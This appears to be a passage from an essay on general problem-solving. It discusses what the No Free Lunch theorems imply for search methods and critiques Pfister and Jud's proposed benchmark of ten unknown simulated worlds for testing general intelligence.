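They do so with far fewer candidates than Pfister and Jud had in mind. Allen and colleagues' program considered roughly twenty placements to solve a typical level, besides those it used to get started. Pfister and Jud are right that success must depend mostly on something other than the number of candidates. Campbell and Dennett give good reasons to doubt that anything could reduce that number to one for a problem that is really new.

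### What the No Free Lunch theorems imply

The No Free Lunch theorems may seem to show that looking for a better method is pointless. Wolpert and Macready considered methods that try one candidate after another, observe the value of each and never repeat one. Let f be a function that assigns a value to every candidate. For any two such methods A and B, and any number of trials m,

Σ P(values observed | f, m, A) = Σ P(values observed | f, m, B)

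where the sum covers every possible function f. If all functions are equally likely, the two methods therefore have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of values.

The assumption that all functions are equally likely is very strong. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and each is either right or wrong. There are 2^1000 ways to label them, but fewer than 2^900 descriptions shorter than 900 bits. So fewer than one labeling in 2^100 has enough of a pattern to save more than a tenth of the space needed to list every label. The theorems therefore average almost entirely over worlds with no pattern to learn. They don't show that all methods are equally good in a world where similar cups behave in similar ways.

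But a method that beats blind guessing must rely on some assumption about the world, and each of the four approaches does. Taking small steps means assuming that a slightly different policy will have slightly different results. In drawing his analogy, Semmelweis assumed that similar symptoms had a similar cause. Pfister's dissertation accepts that assumptions are needed and treats methods of reasoning themselves as assumptions. Generalising from past cases, for example, only helps in worlds where past cases are a guide to future ones. The dissertation gives the female cricket as an extreme example of a useful assumption. Her hearing is connected to her movements so that a male's song makes her walk towards it, and she doesn't have to analyse the sounds around her. A loudspeaker playing the same song would presumably attract her too.

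The theorems also don't show whether search can work without a check. They assume that the solver learns the exact value of every candidate it tries, which is information the manager and the negotiator lack. They count only the number of trials, so a trial that kills a patient counts the same as one that spoils a cup of coffee. They give no reason to prefer either search or its alternatives.

### A benchmark of unknown worlds

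Pfister and Jud propose to test general problem-solving directly by putting a system into ten different simulated worlds that it knows nothing about. In one, it controls a robot on Mars and has to build accommodation for astronauts. In another, it has an alien body on a gas planet with four dimensions and has to produce a certain chemical element. A third is a strategy game against human players, so the system has to anticipate what other agents will do. In a fourth, it can't act at all and has to predict something from past data, such as how well a new product will sell.

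A system would earn more credit for achieving its goals more fully and efficiently. It could never be tested in the same world twice, since it might use what it remembered. Pfister and Jud suggest starting with simpler worlds and making them harder as systems improve. They leave many details open, including how to compare goals as different as a house on Mars and a sales forecast.

Unlike the original grid puzzles, the proposed test would require a system to work out what matters in each world and what its actions do. It would also prevent the system from trying thousands of complete solutions, if each took a long time and efficiency counted. ARC-AGI-3 already tests some of this with its small games, and even hides the goal, but it has no human opponents and no worlds that the player can only watch.

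The result would depend largely on which worlds are chosen. Pfister and Jud want them to be as different as possible, with nothing in common except some regularity. Chollet argued that a test of general intelligence needs a defined range of problems, and that only problems people can understand are suitable. Pfister and Jud reply that any goal will do if someone can measure whether the system has reached it. They don't want to tie machines to human ideas about objects or causes, which might be useless among bacteria or in deep space. But the more varied the worlds become, the less any assumption helps, and the closer the test comes to averaging over all possible problems, as the No Free Lunch theorems do.

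People would probably fail on the four-dimensional planet. If so, a machine's failure there would not show that it was less general than a person, and its success would be little evidence that it could handle a staff shortage. The sales forecast has the opposite problem, because knowledge of human customers would help greatly with real market data, but Pfister and Jud want to reward systems that use little knowledge.

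Developers could also train a system on large numbers of generated worlds, as they can with ARC-AGI puzzles. Pfister and Jud acknowledge that a system could succeed this way to a limited extent. They suggest taking training time into account and requiring the system to be compact. Pfister's dissertation introduces the benchmark as one where a high score requires intelligence, but the chapter that follows makes the same concession as the paper.

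If a compact system with little training succeeded in all ten worlds, that would be impressive evidence that it could form representations and learn quickly from its own actions. Ten successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 26% in other worlds of the same kind. An observer would also have to examine the system's computation, not just its score, to find out whether it had used search, because it might have built a model of each world and tried thousands of plans inside it before every move.
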